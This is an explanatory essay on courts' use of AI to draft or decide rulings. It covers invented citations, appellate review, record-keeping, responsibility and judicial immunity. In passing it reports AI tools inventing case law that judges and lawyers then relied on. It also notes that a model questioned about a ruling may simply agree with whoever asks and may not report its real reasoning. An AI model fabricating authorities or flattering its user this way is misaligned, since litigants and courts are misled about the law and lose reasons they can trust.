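The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeal court would normally presume that the trial judge had followed the law, and would refuse to review the findings of fact. The Court of Appeals of Georgia held that the two invented cases rebutted the presumption. It could not carry out "any meaningful appellate review", so it vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer 2,500 dollars, the most it could impose. It made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order, because it was not allowed to take evidence from outside the record.

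The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) went further in a murder case. The trial court had refused Payne, who was serving a life sentence, a new trial in an order largely prepared by a prosecutor. Nine of the order's citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor first told the Supreme Court that she did not believe the citations had been in her draft, but later admitted using AI for the draft without checking them. The Supreme Court suspended her from practising before it for six months. It vacated the order without ruling on the merits of Payne's request, and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It also required the state to hand over its written communications with the trial court about the draft.

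Vacating the order is a sensible remedy when nobody knows what the judge would have decided without the invented cases. The losing party also gets a new decision, and someone now has a reason to check it. But the remedy works only if that party or the appeal court looks up the citations. A model could write an equally one-sided order that cites only real cases, and the appeal court would still presume that the judge followed the law.

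### Whether the judge decided first

Other courts have asked whether the judge decided the case before using AI. The leading example is *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, from Colombia's Constitutional Court. The mother of an autistic boy had sued his health insurer, which charged the family part of the cost of his treatment and had not paid for his transport to therapy. A municipal judge ruled for her. In January 2023, a second judge upheld that ruling in a judgment that included questions to ChatGPT and its answers.

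The Constitutional Court asked whether a judge or an AI had decided the case. It found no violation of due process, essentially because the judge had consulted ChatGPT after reaching and justifying the decision. In the judgment, he first stated his position, then set out the constitutional rules and a relevant precedent, applied them to the boy's case, and only then announced his questions to ChatGPT. The Court still found that he had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the family's privacy by keeping their personal data out of his questions.

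The order of a judgment is weak evidence of whether the judge wrote the legal analysis before consulting ChatGPT. A judge could ask ChatGPT for the answer first, then write the analysis and put the chat at the end. Including the questions does count in the judge's favour, since someone trying to hide the use of AI would have left them out. But if other courts adopt this test, judges will know to put the chat after the analysis.

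The Constitutional Court left the ruling for the boy in place and widened the insurer's duty to pay for transport. It also ordered the body that administers Colombia's courts to publish guidance on generative AI and circulate the judgment. That body, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), sent the judgment to all judicial staff that October.

A Canadian court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award even though the arbitrator had decided the case before using AI. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties jointly choose, and courts usually cannot overturn an award just because it gets the law wrong. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a dispute over 1,225,000 Canadian dollars in payments for medical services. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline.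 Every legal authority in the award was fictitious.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, concluding on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI. The court did not require expert evidence of AI use. The arbitrator told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he decided the case before the AI contributed anything, as the judge did in the Colombian case. But the Colombian judgment had a legal basis without ChatGPT's answers, whereas the award had no legal authority apart from the invented ones. The Quebec court said that an award might survive if the AI's role was "minimal or peripheral".

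This approach makes more sense than asking only what came first. The test is how much of the justification would remain without the AI's contribution, which a reviewer can check from the text. But it does not show whether the arbitrator delegated the decision. An arbitrator can let a model choose the winner and still pass by verifying every citation afterward, while a careful arbitrator who adds bad citations to a finished award fails.

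American courts have not yet ruled on the same question. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), a consumer named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of Valve, which runs the video game store Steam. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, a summary by the arbitration organization SVAMC, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

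The award also contained claims that neither side had made, such as a remark about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. LaPaglia argued that the parties had agreed to a human arbitrator, so an arbitrator who let AI decide had exceeded his powers. He also cited an exchange in which a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the style suggested it did. Valve replied that this was LaPaglia's only real evidence, and that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for filing AI-invented citations, as The Volokh Conspiracy recounts in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025).

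The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 because the dispute did not involve the 75,000 dollars needed for a federal case of this kind. It did not consider whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would matter. The award therefore stands, and Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no later development. LaPaglia would have had a hard time proving that the arbitrator used AI. An unsupported remark about Roblox is suspicious, but humans also add things they half remember, and ChatGPT's opinion of a paragraph's style is very weak evidence of who wrote it.

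### The record a reviewer would need

Better records would have settled many of these disputes. For an AI-rendered ruling, or an AI-drafted one in which the model had a substantial role, a reviewer would need:

- **The model and its settings:** the exact version, the temperature, the seed and the supporting software, so that an expert can try to reproduce the output.
- **The instructions:** everything the court, the clerk and the provider told the model, including any hint about who should win.
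- **The materials:** the case file as the model received it, along with any search results or earlier rulings that the software added.
- **Every run:** all outputs with their times, including discarded drafts and any notes the model wrote before answering.
- **The human edits:** each change to the draft, who made it and when, and who approved the final version.

In the deposit case, the instructions might show that the clerk asked for "an opinion for the landlord" before the judge had read the file. The list of runs might show that the tenant won the first four and the landlord won the fifth, which the court issued. Neither fact would appear in the opinion. The edits might show that the judge rewrote the passage on the burden of proof, which would be good evidence that a human had thought about it.

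A log of AI use does not record when a judge made up their mind. To record this, the judge could write a short dated note of the result and the main reason before opening the tool. In the Colombian case, such a note would have been far better evidence of whether the judge decided before using AI than the order of the paragraphs was. Liu's experiments with judges who wrote first suggest that writing the note might also improve the decision.

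Records can also protect judges from unfair suspicion. In February 2026, an appeal opinion in the Texas voting case apparently raised doubts about Judge Xavier Rodriguez's use of AI. JetStream, a company that sells AI security software, objected that he had run his experiment with AI only after writing his own findings. A dated log could have settled whether he wrote the findings first.

The strongest objection to keeping such a record is that courts protect the secrecy of deliberation. American lawyers may not question judges about how they reached a decision, and clerks' drafts normally stay private. The Quebec court relied on the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret when it held that he could not delegate the drafting. Judges who expect the losing party to read every question they ask a model may stop asking useful ones, such as what is wrong with their argument.

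This objection is weak for an AI-rendered ruling, because there is no human deliberation to protect. For an AI-drafted ruling, the court could keep the log sealed and let the appeal judges open it if the appellant shows a specific reason for doubt, such as a citation to a non-existent case. The parties could receive a shorter statement of which tool the judge used and for what. But a tenant appealing a well-written opinion with no obvious errors may have no specific reason to offer. Appeal courts could partly address this problem by opening a random sample of logs each year.

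### Rerunning the case

If the appeal court uses the same model as the court below, the simplest form of review is to run the case file through the model again. Suppose the model has decided 1,000 deposit cases. It would decide 860 correctly every time, 60 wrongly every time, and each of the other 80 correctly half the time. The first set of rulings will contain about 100 errors, which are the 60 cases it always gets wrong and about half of the other 80.

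Now every losing party appeals, and the result of a second run replaces the first. About 20 of the wrong rulings become right, but about 20 of the right ones become wrong, so the total number of errors is still 100. The 60 stubborn errors all remain, and the tenants affected now have two rulings against them, which makes the mistake look better supported than it is.

A second human judge with the same error rate would not reduce the total number of errors either, if that judge only decided the case again. Appeals are worth having because the second decision is usually better informed. The tenant tells the appeal court what he thinks went wrong, and several judges can concentrate on that point. Running the same system again on the original file has none of these advantages, so it should not count as review.

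The appeal court could instead give the model the opinion and the tenant's objections, and ask it to look for mistakes. This is closer to real review, because the model has something new to consider. It might well find an invented statute or a sum that doesn't add up. But the earlier ruling may influence it in ways unrelated to the merits. Suttle and Lillis's one-sided trials suggest that a model shown its own earlier answer may accept an appellant's objections too easily. Young's tests suggest that it could also stick to the earlier ruling without saying so.

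Federal law in the United States bars judges from hearing appeals from their own decisions. The purpose of this rule seems to apply to AI too, though its text does not mention software. A model that misunderstands "fair wear and tear" when it decides a case will probably misunderstand it again on appeal. A model from another company is a better reviewer because it should share fewer of these errors, though the Thai exam study suggests it will probably share some.

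Reruns are more useful for narrower questions. They can confirm that the published ruling is what the system produced and help determine whether an error affected the result. English courts, for example, will set aside an arbitral award for a serious irregularity only if it caused substantial injustice. Mayer Brown explains that the challenger must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. When the decision-maker is human, the court has to guess whether that is so. No judge at the *Fitch* hearing could have removed the invented citations from Wingate's memory to see whether the ruling would change.

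When a model wrote the ruling, an appeal court can sometimes test whether an error affected the outcome. Suppose the instructions in the deposit case wrongly told the model that tenants must prove where a stain came from. The appeal court runs the file 100 times with that rule and 100 times with the correct one. If the landlord wins 88 runs with the wrong rule and 31 with the correct one, the error clearly mattered. If he still wins 86 with the correct rule, the error probably made little difference to the model's rulings. The court would still have to decide whether the landlord should win, because the model can be wrong for other reasons. The test is also harder to apply when the model invents a precedent while writing, because there is no faulty instruction to correct.

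A shared model would also make some problems harder to remedy on appeal. In *Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit could send the case to another judge who had no part in the earlier orders. If every court in a district used the same model, the model that made the first ruling would also decide the reassigned case. The appeal court would need to send the case to a human judge, or at least to a different system.

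## Who can answer for an AI ruling

An appeal may get the tenant a new decision, but somebody should still explain the old one. Suppose the court's model ruled for the landlord, and tests later show that the tenant would have won if his papers had come first in the prompt. He may want to know why this happened, whether anyone will face consequences and who will return his 1,200 dollars, and a different person may have to answer each question.

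### Answerability, accountability and liability

People are answerable for a decision if others can demand their reasons and they can respond. They are accountable if they owe an account to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. They are liable if the law requires them to compensate someone for harm.

This definition of accountability follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A trial judge usually answers to more than one forum. An appeal court can reverse the ruling, for example, and in many countries a judicial council can discipline the judge.

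The legal philosopher Antony Duff separates answerability from liability. In *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (2024), he explains that a criminal court calls defendants to answer a charge and, if the prosecution proves the wrong, to answer for it. They are liable to conviction and punishment only if they cannot offer an answer that clears them. Similarly, a tenant who breaks a window to escape a fire has to explain the damage, but has a good answer. Duff's "liability" is wider than a duty to pay compensation, because it includes punishment.

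Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that moral responsibility also comes in distinct kinds. According to a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others. A judge who misreads a lease shows poor judgment, but not necessarily disregard for the tenant. Unlike Bovens's accountability, Shoemaker's is a matter of moral attitudes and needs no forum. Smith's (2012) reply to the 2011 paper, which has the same main title, defends a unified account of responsibility.

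Whoever is right about morality, institutions do divide these roles. A judge who signs an opinion without reading it is accountable, because a council can discipline him or her, but has no reasons of his or her own to give for the result. A retired judge who explains an old ruling to students answers for it, though a council can no longer discipline him or her. If the state repays the tenant, it meets a liability, though the officials who handle the payment may know nothing about his case.

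### The responsibility-gap argument

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. When a machine learns from data, neither its makers nor its users can fully foresee or control its behaviour.
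3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using the machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with this gap. In the deposit case, the developer never saw the tenant's file, the court did not know that the order of the papers would matter, and no judge read the draft. Each can truthfully say they did not foresee this ruling.

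But the first premise requires too much foresight. Suppose the court's tests had shown that swapping the order of the papers changes 3% of rulings. If the model decides 10,000 cases a year, the court can expect about 300 of them to depend on the order, even though it can't predict which. A court that uses the model anyway bears some responsibility, and so does a court that never ran the test.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap or think people can close it. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), points out that automated systems usually work with people who set their goals and supervise them, and he looks for responsibility in that collaboration. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022),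 Maximilian Kiener accepts for the sake of argument that the gap exists. He proposes that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system simply by undertaking to answer for it, even after the harm has happened.

These replies work well for accountability and liability, since a legislature can decide who must report to whom and who must pay. They work less well for answerability, because the court can tell the tenant why it let a model decide deposit cases but not why he lost. Nobody there weighed the lease against the stain. A judge could accept Kiener's invitation and promise to answer, but to give reasons the judge would have to read the file, form a view and say whether the ruling should stand. The tenant would then get genuine reasons, but for a new decision. A fairly narrow part of Matthias's gap therefore remains. People can answer for using an AI system to decide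 cases, but nobody can answer for the individual result.

### Blame for the nearest human

Naming someone to answer for an AI ruling risks making that person take the blame for the system's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the confused pilots in control.

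A judge could end up in the same position. The average Brazilian judge issues 8.6 final rulings a day, which leaves at most about 56 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Suppose a court introduces AI drafting and raises the target to 40 rulings a day, or 12 minutes each. Its judges might have time to check the citations, but not to read every file. If a bad ruling gets through, the court can discipline the judge who signed it without lowering the target.

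Holding a judge responsible for a ruling she couldn't control is unfair to her and does little for the tenant, because the next judge will have the same 12 minutes. A court that wants its judges to answer for AI drafts has to give them time to read the file, access to the model's instructions and freedom to reject the draft. The Chinese system that reportedly alerts supervisors when judges depart from its recommendation reduces that freedom. Judges take a risk if they reject the recommendation, and may still be blamed if they follow it and it is wrong.

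### The judge, the court, the developer, the state and the model

No single candidate can do everything the tenant might want.

| Candidate | What it can know | What it can explain | What it can correct | What it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who signs | The file and the draft, given time | His or her own reasons, if any | This ruling, until it is final | Reversal, discipline, loss of reputation |
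| Court that adopts the system | Test results and error rates | Why it chose the system and how it uses it | Instructions, settings and workloads | Public criticism, loss of permission to use the system |
| Developer | Training methods and general weaknesses | How it built and tested the model | The model, for every user | Lost contracts, and penalties where the law allows them |
| State | Reports from the courts | Why the law permits such rulings | Laws and budgets | Compensation from public funds, lost elections |
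| Model | The text it receives | Possible reasons for the ruling | A draft, if someone asks | Nothing that clearly matters to it |

Of those who might answer for an AI ruling, only the judge can both know the case file and change the ruling. That is a good reason to start with the judge, but the errors most typical of a model show up across many cases, and a judge sees only a few of those cases, while the court has them all.

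A court can also decide how its judges use an AI tool, and can end that use. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a 14-week trial in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialized assistants for tasks such as translation, revising text and finding provisions in legal codes. The court tested each assistant with ten questions, held weekly meetings, excluded the final drafting of judgments from the trial and could end the project at any time. Several judges had already been using ChatGPT and similar tools on their own, and no court can supervise that kind of use.

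The trial also shows how much a court depends on others. It ran on Microsoft's software, and the court could not guarantee that all processing would stay in Canada, so it told judges not to enter confidential information about ongoing cases. The report first recommends building technical expertise inside the court. Of the 19 judges who completed the final survey, 89% considered the assistants' limitations understandable and manageable, but this is their own opinion and does not show how many of the assistants' mistakes they caught.

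A developer could correct a weakness for every court at once. It should answer for choices such as training a model on lawyers' ratings that favor drafts in which the real grounds are hidden. Developers of general chatbots mostly display a warning that AI can make mistakes, which a commentary in National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, compares to fine print. But the developer should not be the one to explain why the tenant lost, because it has no authority over deposits and would have too much influence over the court if it could settle what the ruling meant.

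The state can change the law that allows AI rulings and pay for the damage they cause. But it is poorly suited to explain a single case, because judicial independence means that a minister should not defend or rewrite a court's reasons. The tenant may therefore have to go to the judge or a replacement for reasons, to the court for an account of the system, and to the state for compensation.

### When the model replies to questions

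The tenant could also paste the ruling into the model and ask why it mattered that he had no photograph. The model replies that tenants must prove where a stain came from. He objects that the statute puts this burden on the landlord, and the model agrees and says the ruling was wrong. He has received reasons and an admission of error, which is more than many litigants get from a human judge.

These were probably not the reasons for the ruling. The model bases its reply on the ruling and the tenant's question, and normally has no record of the calculations behind the ruling. Another company's model could have given the same answer, so the reply is more like a commentator's reading of the opinion than a judge's account of a decision. The admission is also weak evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user might admit the opposite to the landlord.

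Answering for a ruling also involves a relationship between people. According to *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, people always answer for something to somebody, and the practice they belong to determines who is entitled to ask. Whoever asks must take the answer seriously and be ready to answer in return. The tenant has standing to question the court that took his deposit. The model, however, holds no office and has made no commitments, and as far as we know, it loses nothing by giving a bad answer.

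A court could give such exchanges legal effect, for example by sending a case to a human judge whenever the model's output includes an admission of error and a clerk confirms the error. This might be an inexpensive and useful safeguard, but the remedy would come from the court's rule rather than the admission itself.

A future model might be able to answer for its decisions. Shoemaker's theory allows someone to be responsible in one sense and not in another. A model that remembered its rulings, reported its reasoning faithfully and stuck to its stated reasons in later cases might have answerability, the sense that concerns judgment, but could still lack accountability if no consequence mattered to it. Today's models cannot even be relied on to report their reasoning faithfully, so a court should treat their replies as suggestions about what went wrong and check them.

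### Rules that name the judge

Courts that have written rules on AI mostly make the judge responsible. The High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, released its policy on 4 April 2026 (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). Under the policy, which TaxGuru reproduces, judges are personally responsible for every order in their name. They cannot delegate or share this responsibility, or defend themselves by blaming an AI tool. Anyone who signs AI output is solely responsible for it, and assistants who use AI must tell the judge. Breaching the policy is misconduct and can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

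The policy also forbids judges to have AI write a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". The ban reflects the fact that a judge who reviews a draft may not have made its reasons their own. Judges may use AI for research, including "statutory interpretation", and to outline a judgment, but not "directly or indirectly" for judicial reasoning or applying the law. The boundary between these uses is unclear. A judge who asks a model what "wear" means in a deposit statute might be doing permitted research or forbidden legal reasoning.

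The High Court has also dealt with a state tax officer who admitted using AI to draft an order that relied on non-existent judgments, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. In August 2026 the court told the tax authorities to follow their instructions on AI and warned that violations would be contempt of court. National rules may follow, since the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) was open for public comment until 20 June.

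Quebec's rules followed a suspected mistake by a judge. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Superior Court decision cited cases that did not exist. The decision, in a commercial fraud case, ordered payment of more than 120 million dollars. The defendants have appealed. National's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. L'Écho de Laval's *Les juges en chef émettent des directives strictes aux juges* (2026) says the report created a sense of urgency among judges. The chief justices of the province's courts signed joint guidelines on 31 August and published them four days later.

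According to the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the judge remains entirely responsible for the legal reasoning, the facts, the citations and the consequences of using AI. No one may attribute an error to the tool. Judges should not use generative AI to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft any part of the analysis. They may use it for tasks such as a purely descriptive summary of what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide which parts of the testimony are relevant or credible.

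Judges can use an optional checklist to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. It also covers whether their use of AI would hold up if they explained it to a colleague or if it were disclosed to the public. The questions are good for establishing whether a judge could answer for the reasons. But the guidelines are recommendations and the checklist is not binding, so judges can skip it without breaking a rule.

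A Canadian lawyer, Dmitry Shniger, objects that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use AI properly, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). This is a little harsh, since the guidelines also include a short list of acceptable uses, with conditions for each. A more serious weakness is that the chief justices rest their case partly on sweeping claims they don't argue for, such as that generative AI does not understand law and only simulates reasoning. Better models will make these claims harder to defend. But their rule doesn't depend on them, because even a model that reasoned flawlessly would hold no judicial office and could not suffer the consequences that a disciplined judge does.

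Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, reports that the Canadian Judicial Council updated its AI guidelines in October. They cover federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, who now have a second set of guidelines to follow. The Council considers searching the evidence for inconsistencies a high-risk use of AI, but allows it if judges verify the results independently. The Quebec checklist advises against asking AI to assess consistency at all. The Council also states that individual judges generally need not disclose their use of AI, although courts must be open about the systems they deploy. A tenant may therefore not know that the judge used a model, and so have no reason to ask about it.

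In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends that the state's chief justice consider developing public guidelines for all judicial officers. The Commission wants the guidelines to prohibit using AI for judicial decision-making but allow supportive uses. Everyone the Commission consulted on the prohibition supported it, although the Supreme Court of Victoria had said it had no plans to issue guidelines.

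The Commission is concerned about the risk of bad output, but it also argues that a judge's essential task is to think about the arguments and reach his or her own conclusion. It quotes Australia's chief justice, Stephen Gageler, who thinks a model could already produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. It also cites the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who distinguishes exercising judgment from predicting or simulating a decision. Volokh would reply that the parties need a good decision, however the decision-maker reached it. The Commission's view is stronger when the tenant wants someone to answer for the ruling, because a prediction of what judges would say gives him nobody to ask.

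### Signing without forming a view

These rules can make a judge accountable for an opinion, but they cannot supply reasons the judge never had. A judge who signs an AI draft unread can apologise for it, withdraw it or accept discipline, much as Judge Wingate admitted a lapse in the Mississippi case. But if the tenant asks why the stain was not ordinary wear, that judge can only read out the draft or begin to consider the case.

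Australian courts already require judges to pay attention. In *Cesan v The Queen* (2008), the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial after a judge repeatedly fell asleep during a jury trial. Inattention is harder to detect when nobody sees the judge at work. The Commission quotes a Victorian decision, *DPP v Harika*, in which the court said that judicial officers must turn their minds to the issues. To determine whether they have done so, "one turns to the reasons". Like review for adequate reasons, this method fails if a model wrote the reasons.

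Most judges will read the draft, but reading it may not be enough. Evidence from medicine suggests that experienced professionals can look at a case themselves and still follow bad advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

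Experience therefore helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the experts' answers were still wrong too. Unlike a category on a screen, a legal draft contains arguments the judge can check. Those arguments could make a mistake easier to spot or a wrong result more convincing. No comparable experiment appears to have tested judges with AI drafts.

There are some reasons to expect a similar effect. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that seeing any single answer can anchor a person's thinking. They cite Spamann's seven-country experiment, in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences at least as much as precedent did, though precedent barely mattered there. They also suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, where its answers may be least reliable. Judge Newsom, for example, consulted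 chatbots about the trampoline only after hours of thought and an unhelpful search through dictionaries. This is only one judge's experience, but it fits how people usually ask for advice.

Forming a view first, as Quebec's checklist suggests, should protect the result from the model's influence, but it protects the reasons less well. A judge who has already decided for the landlord may accept a poor argument because it supports that result, which is the risk Liu and Li saw in Shenzhen. Nielsen and colleagues propose software that shows several of a model's answers side by side and highlights the differences. In the deposit case, a judge who saw 14 drafts for the tenant and six for the landlord would at least have to choose between them.

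Judges can also trust machines too little. Nielsen and colleagues cite research in which only around 10% of judges did better than a tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Most of the others would presumably have made better predictions by following it. So a judge who defers to a good model may decide more cases correctly but be less able to explain the decisions. That may be reasonable for a prediction, but a court that rules on what a tenant owes is also supposed to explain its ruling.

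A court could test whether its judges can answer for the AI-drafted rulings they sign. In a random sample of cases, a colleague could ask the judge to explain, without looking at the draft, what the losing side's best argument was, why it failed and what evidence would have changed the result. At ten minutes a case, checking 5% of 10,000 rulings a year would take about 83 hours of the judges' time and the same amount of their colleagues' time. A judge who could not answer would have to decide the case again before signing.

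## Liability and immunity for wrong AI rulings

Suppose the tenant loses the deposit case because the court's model wrongly required him to prove where the stain came from. He loses the 1,200 dollar deposit, pays 400 dollars to an expert who finds the mistake, and pays 80 dollars in interest on a loan for his next deposit. If the expert finds the mistake before the appeal deadline, the tenant can appeal and get the deposit back from the landlord. If the expert finds it after the deadline, the tenant has to look for someone else to cover his loss of 1,680 dollars.

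### Judicial immunity

In common-law countries, judicial immunity protects judges from claims for damages over their judicial acts, however bad the mistake. The leading American case is *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), which grew out of the trial of John Surratt for the murder of Abraham Lincoln. After the trial, the judge accused one of Surratt's lawyers, Joseph Bradley, of threatening him, and barred Bradley from practising in that court. Bradley denied the threat and sued the judge for 20,000 dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges of courts with general powers are immune even if they act maliciously or corruptly.

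Judicial immunity has two exceptions. Under *Bradley*, a judge is not immune when acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction" over the subject of the case. For example, a judge whose court deals only with wills would lose immunity by trying someone for a crime. Immunity also doesn't cover nonjudicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court determined whether an act was judicial by asking whether judges normally perform that kind of act and whether the parties were dealing with the judge in his judicial capacity.

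*Stump* shows how narrow both exceptions are. In 1971 an Indiana mother asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilization of her 15-year-old daughter. He signed the petition the same day, without holding a hearing, notifying the girl or appointing anyone to represent her. The girl went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix, and learned the truth about two years later, after she had married and could not become pregnant. The Court held, by five votes to three, that Stump was immune, because no Indiana law had barred his court from considering such a petition and judges often approve petitions about minors' affairs.

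The U.S. Supreme Court's *Forrester v. White* (1988) explains the purposes of judicial immunity. In medieval times it apparently discouraged losing parties from attacking a judgment through a separate lawsuit, which helped make judgments final and appeals the normal way to correct them. Immunity also protects judges' independence. Judges constantly disappoint people, and if those people could sue, judges might avoid the rulings most likely to provoke a lawsuit, which would be hard to detect. Litigants can usually have mistakes corrected on appeal, which doesn't threaten the judge personally. The Court admitted that judges, who largely created these immunities, may be more sensitive to the harm lawsuits do to courts than to the same harm elsewhere.

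An appeal is no help to someone who doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Justice Lewis Powell dissented in *Stump* because the girl had no chance to challenge an order kept from her. A tenant who never learns that a model decided his case faces a similar but less severe problem.

### Stradford's week in custody

Australia recently adopted an equally broad rule. Its courts had never settled whether lower-court judges had the same immunity as higher-court judges. The question reached the High Court in *Queensland v Mr Stradford (a pseudonym)* (2025) after Judge Salvatore Vasta sentenced a man to 12 months in jail for contempt during the man's property dispute with his wife. Vasta wrongly believed that another judge had already found Stradford in contempt for failing to disclose financial documents. Stradford spent six days in custody, where he suffered violence and had suicidal thoughts,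 before Vasta suspended the order.

An appeal court set the order aside, and Stradford then sued. He won 309,000 Australian dollars, including 50,000 in punitive damages against Vasta personally, according to AAP's *Immunity dilemma for High Court over judge's error*. In February 2025 the High Court reversed that result, holding that judges of all Australian courts are immune for anything they do in the exercise, "or purported exercise", of their judicial function.

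The High Court wanted a test that lets a court dismiss hopeless claims before trial, so it rejected any exception that depends on what the judge was thinking. Disappointed litigants often allege malice, and under such an exception judges would have to testify about how they had decided. The High Court thought judges should give their reasons only once, in the judgment. Stradford's remedies were an appeal, a complaint that might lead to discipline or removal, and perhaps a discretionary "act of grace" payment from the government.

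Parker (2025), in *Should you be allowed to sue a judge?*, replies that most people cannot afford an appeal and that parliaments rarely remove judges. Parker suggests letting claimants sue a judge if they first get permission by proving malice or recklessness. Insurance could pay the damages. This proposal would have helped Stradford more than the tenant, whose judge probably did nothing worse than trust a draft. It would also require the inquiry into the judge's mind that the High Court wanted to avoid.

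### *Phillips v. Parlade*

An American court has considered whether a judge loses immunity by leaving the decision to AI. The claimant, T. Matthew Phillips, is a California lawyer who represented himself in a Nevada family case. Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips said his motions did contain the heading, but not entirely in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had read the motions and that Parlade had not checked its work.

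Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. Berman's *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* quotes his claim that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence to issue a judicial ruling". Phillips tried to use both exceptions, arguing that a ruling made without human thought isn't a judicial act and that a judge who delegates the whole decision acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction.

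The federal court in Nevada dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. To decide whether the act was judicial, it considered four factors:

1. whether the act is a normal judicial function;
2. whether the events took place in the judge's chambers;
3. whether the controversy centred on a case pending before the judge;
4. whether the events arose from a confrontation with the judge in his or her official capacity.

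The court found the act judicial because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute was about Phillips's pending case, and he had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers. It added that he had cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. A human reader might also insist on capital letters. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the court asks whether the claimant could win if the alleged facts were true. Under the decision, Parlade would therefore have been immune even if AI had made the ruling.

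It is still a weak precedent, because a federal trial court's decisions do not bind other courts and Phillips was a poor advocate for a new legal theory. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with state courts, and he had won none.

### Immunity when nobody exercised judgment

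*Bradley* protects a judge's freedom to act "upon his own convictions". A judge who signs a model's ruling unread has no convictions about the case, so the threat of a lawsuit can't distort them. The threat might even help by making the judge read the file. On this reasoning, Phillips's first argument was better than the result suggests.

But a rule also has to work for judges who did think about the case. If a claim that the judge relied totally on AI removed immunity, many losing litigants would make it, most with no better evidence than Phillips's capital letters. Judges who had decided their cases themselves would then have to prove it in court. Finality also matters as much for an AI ruling as for any other. The landlord has won, and a second lawsuit over who should have won would reopen the dispute.

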